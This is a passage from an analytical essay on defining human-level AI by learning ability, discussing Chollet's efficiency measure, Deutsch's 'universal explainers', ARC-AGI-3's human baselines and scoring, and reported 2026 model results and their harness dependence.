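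The proposed fix is also easy to apply. The rule for the floor, the typical adult and the pool already has the required form, {t ∈ T : f(t) ≥ θ}, where T is the set of tasks, f(t) is the share of people who can do task t and θ is the threshold. A claim that leaves out the tasks, the people or the threshold becomes complete once they are added, but no extra information could make Russell's set well defined.

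### Comparing what people can learn

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better idea, which is to judge a system by what it can learn rather than what it can already do. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, likewise sees AGI as the ability to figure out how to do things one can't yet do.

Chollet gave the idea a mathematical form in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task adds

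ω × G/(P + E)

to a learner's score. G is how much the task differs from anything the learner has practised, P is the relevant knowledge the learner started with, E is the experience it needed, and ω is the weight of the task. Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, both starting with knowledge worth 100 games of practice. One needs 100 more games and the other 400. The first gets G/200 and the second G/500, so the first learner scores two and a half times as high, although they now play equally well.

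Judging people by what they can learn solves much of the exclusion problem. Hardly anyone is a physicist, but almost everyone has learned a language, a job and the layout of a town. In the small world of Ruth, Omar and Ines, nobody could do more than one of the three tasks, but given a few years, each could probably learn to set a wrist, tune a piano and translate a contract. A definition based on what they can learn therefore has a good chance of including all three, without limiting the standard to what they can all do now.

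But differences in talent remain no matter how long people train. Yampolskiy points out that only a tiny share of people can do leading research in quantum physics, and lack of time isn't the only reason.

Learning speed raises the same difficulty, since half of people learn any given skill more slowly than the median. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The phrase "a human" is as ambiguous here as in definitions based on existing skills. The person who learns languages fastest is unlikely to be the fastest at learning the violin. If a machine has to match the fastest learner of each skill, this is again the pooled standard, which no person meets.

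A learning standard can still include nearly everyone if the bar is low enough. For example, it might require a system to learn most everyday skills within three times the time the median adult takes. Nearly everyone would meet this standard because it doesn't require every skill and allows extra time, but a similarly lenient standard for existing skills could include them too. The real advantage of testing learning is that it shows how a system might handle a task nobody prepared it for.

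### One capacity that people share

The physicist David Deutsch would reject the idea of a bar that people clear by different margins. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as "universal explainers". His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Computers become universal all at once. A machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run.
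2. The ability to create explanations is similar. A mind that has it can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, and can use paper or a computer if its own memory runs out.
3. So the ability does not come in degrees. A mind either has it or lacks it.
4. People have it, so they differ in what they know and what interests them, not in what they could come to understand.

On this view, "human-level" has a precise meaning, and almost everyone meets the standard, including both Einstein and an ordinary postman. A machine meets it if and only if it can create explanations, regardless of how fast it is, how much it knows or how many benchmarks it passes.

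The comparison with computers also shows the weakness of the view. A home computer from 1985 and a modern supercomputer are both universal, given enough memory, but only the supercomputer can forecast tomorrow's weather in time. Similarly, two people might both be able to understand general relativity in principle, while one needs three years and the other three hundred. Anyone who wants to hire a physicist, or to know when machines will do physics, needs to know how long the learning takes.

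It is also hard to see what would count against Deutsch's fourth step. If a student never grasps calculus, Deutsch can say that the student lost interest or held on to a mistaken idea. That may be true, but he could say it whatever the student did. The same goes for a machine that fails to explain something. A test can show that a mind has produced a particular explanation, but no finite number of tests can show that it could produce every possible explanation.

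### Games without instructions

Chollet's definition leads more easily to a test. He and the ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 games to measure how efficiently a newcomer learns. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers gave no instructions and left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are secret.

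A machine's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the machine takes, up to a limit slightly above full marks. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero.

The foundation recruited members of the public as players at a testing centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any skill or trying to match the wider population. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game completed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. They also discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through without much effort.

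People with a free weekday in San Francisco may not be typical of adults, but the two-person rule matters more. The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but its tests show this only for the players as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In 15 of the 25 public games, most players failed to finish, and the secret games are harder.

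momom2, a LessWrong user, complained that the foundation had set 100 per cent by the people who succeeded, without saying what people score on average. The public results allow a partial answer. For five games they show how far every player got, which puts a ceiling on the score that the scoring rule could have given each of them.

| Public game | Finished every level | Highest possible average score |
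|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

The five ceilings average 67 per cent, and the players' actual scores would be lower if some of them wasted moves. So a typical tester would score well below 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The best models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, so the gap between them and people was real, but it was smaller than the difference between 100 per cent and 1 per cent.

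The foundation has also changed the baseline. At first h was the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. Because one lucky run could set that number, the foundation replaced it with the median among the players who finished the level. The median is more lenient, but it still leaves out everyone who did not finish. If 42 per cent of players finish, the median finisher has done better than 79 per cent of everyone who tried.

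### Astra's scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results on the secret games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with another harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The provider adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long records to save space.

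Astra's memory therefore made a large difference. OpenAI had found the same with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because the testers in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. They would probably have done much worse if they had forgotten everything after each move except a few written notes.

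With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The baseline comes only from people who finished the level, so Astra's lead over the typical tester was larger than the phrase "median person" implies. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when the machines succeeded. It now finds that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

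Other companies caught up quickly. By mid-November ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. About eight months earlier, the test had been almost impossible for machines.

The score counts only actions, so it leaves out the time and money spent on thinking. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers cost about $13 for each game they tried. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because ARC Prize paid people mostly for their time. The score also leaves out P, the knowledge a learner starts with, which is a more serious omission under Chollet's definition. A person starts with a lifetime of experience, and Astra starts with its training, which may have included many similar games. Outsiders don't know what that training contained, so they can't work out how efficiently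 Astra learned in Chollet's full sense.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning when Astra came close to one. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed and expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Because the warning dates from the launch, critics who repeat it now aren't moving the bar after a machine has cleared it. Solving these games may be necessary but not sufficient for general learning.

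There is some evidence that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't sufficient to show that a system is general. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team from Tufa Labs won the foundation's open competition on the benchmark with 72.6 per cent, using a system that runs without an internet connection. Entrants build their systems for the competition, and nobody suggests that this one could hold a conversation or do a job. We know from Astra's other results, rather than from its score on the games, that it can do much more than play them.

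### Learning over months

The games also cover only a small part of what people mean by learning. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Someone who spends six months learning a new job works for about 1,000 hours, roughly 8,000 times as long. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the player always knows when a level is complete. A new nurse or accountant may wait weeks to discover a mistake, and much of what they learn comes from colleagues who explain things, disagree with each other or leave things out.

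People also retain what they learn at work. A tester who played nine games presumably became a little better at games of this kind. The standard harness keeps Astra's notes only for the length of a single game, and playing doesn't change the model itself. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, and solving a puzzle in ten minutes doesn't show whether a newer model has overcome that weakness.

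A comparison between a machine and a person can also reverse as they learn over a long period. Suppose a machine does 70 per cent of an office job correctly on its first day and 75 per cent after six months, while a new clerk starts at 20 per cent and reaches 90. Whether the machine learns as well as a person depends on when the employer compares them, so a learning standard needs a length of time as well as a population and a set of tasks.

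A direct test would put a machine and several new employees in the same job, give them the same help, and compare them every month. The test would take half a year, and the machine would probably be out of date before the results came in. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between the beginning of September and the middle of November.
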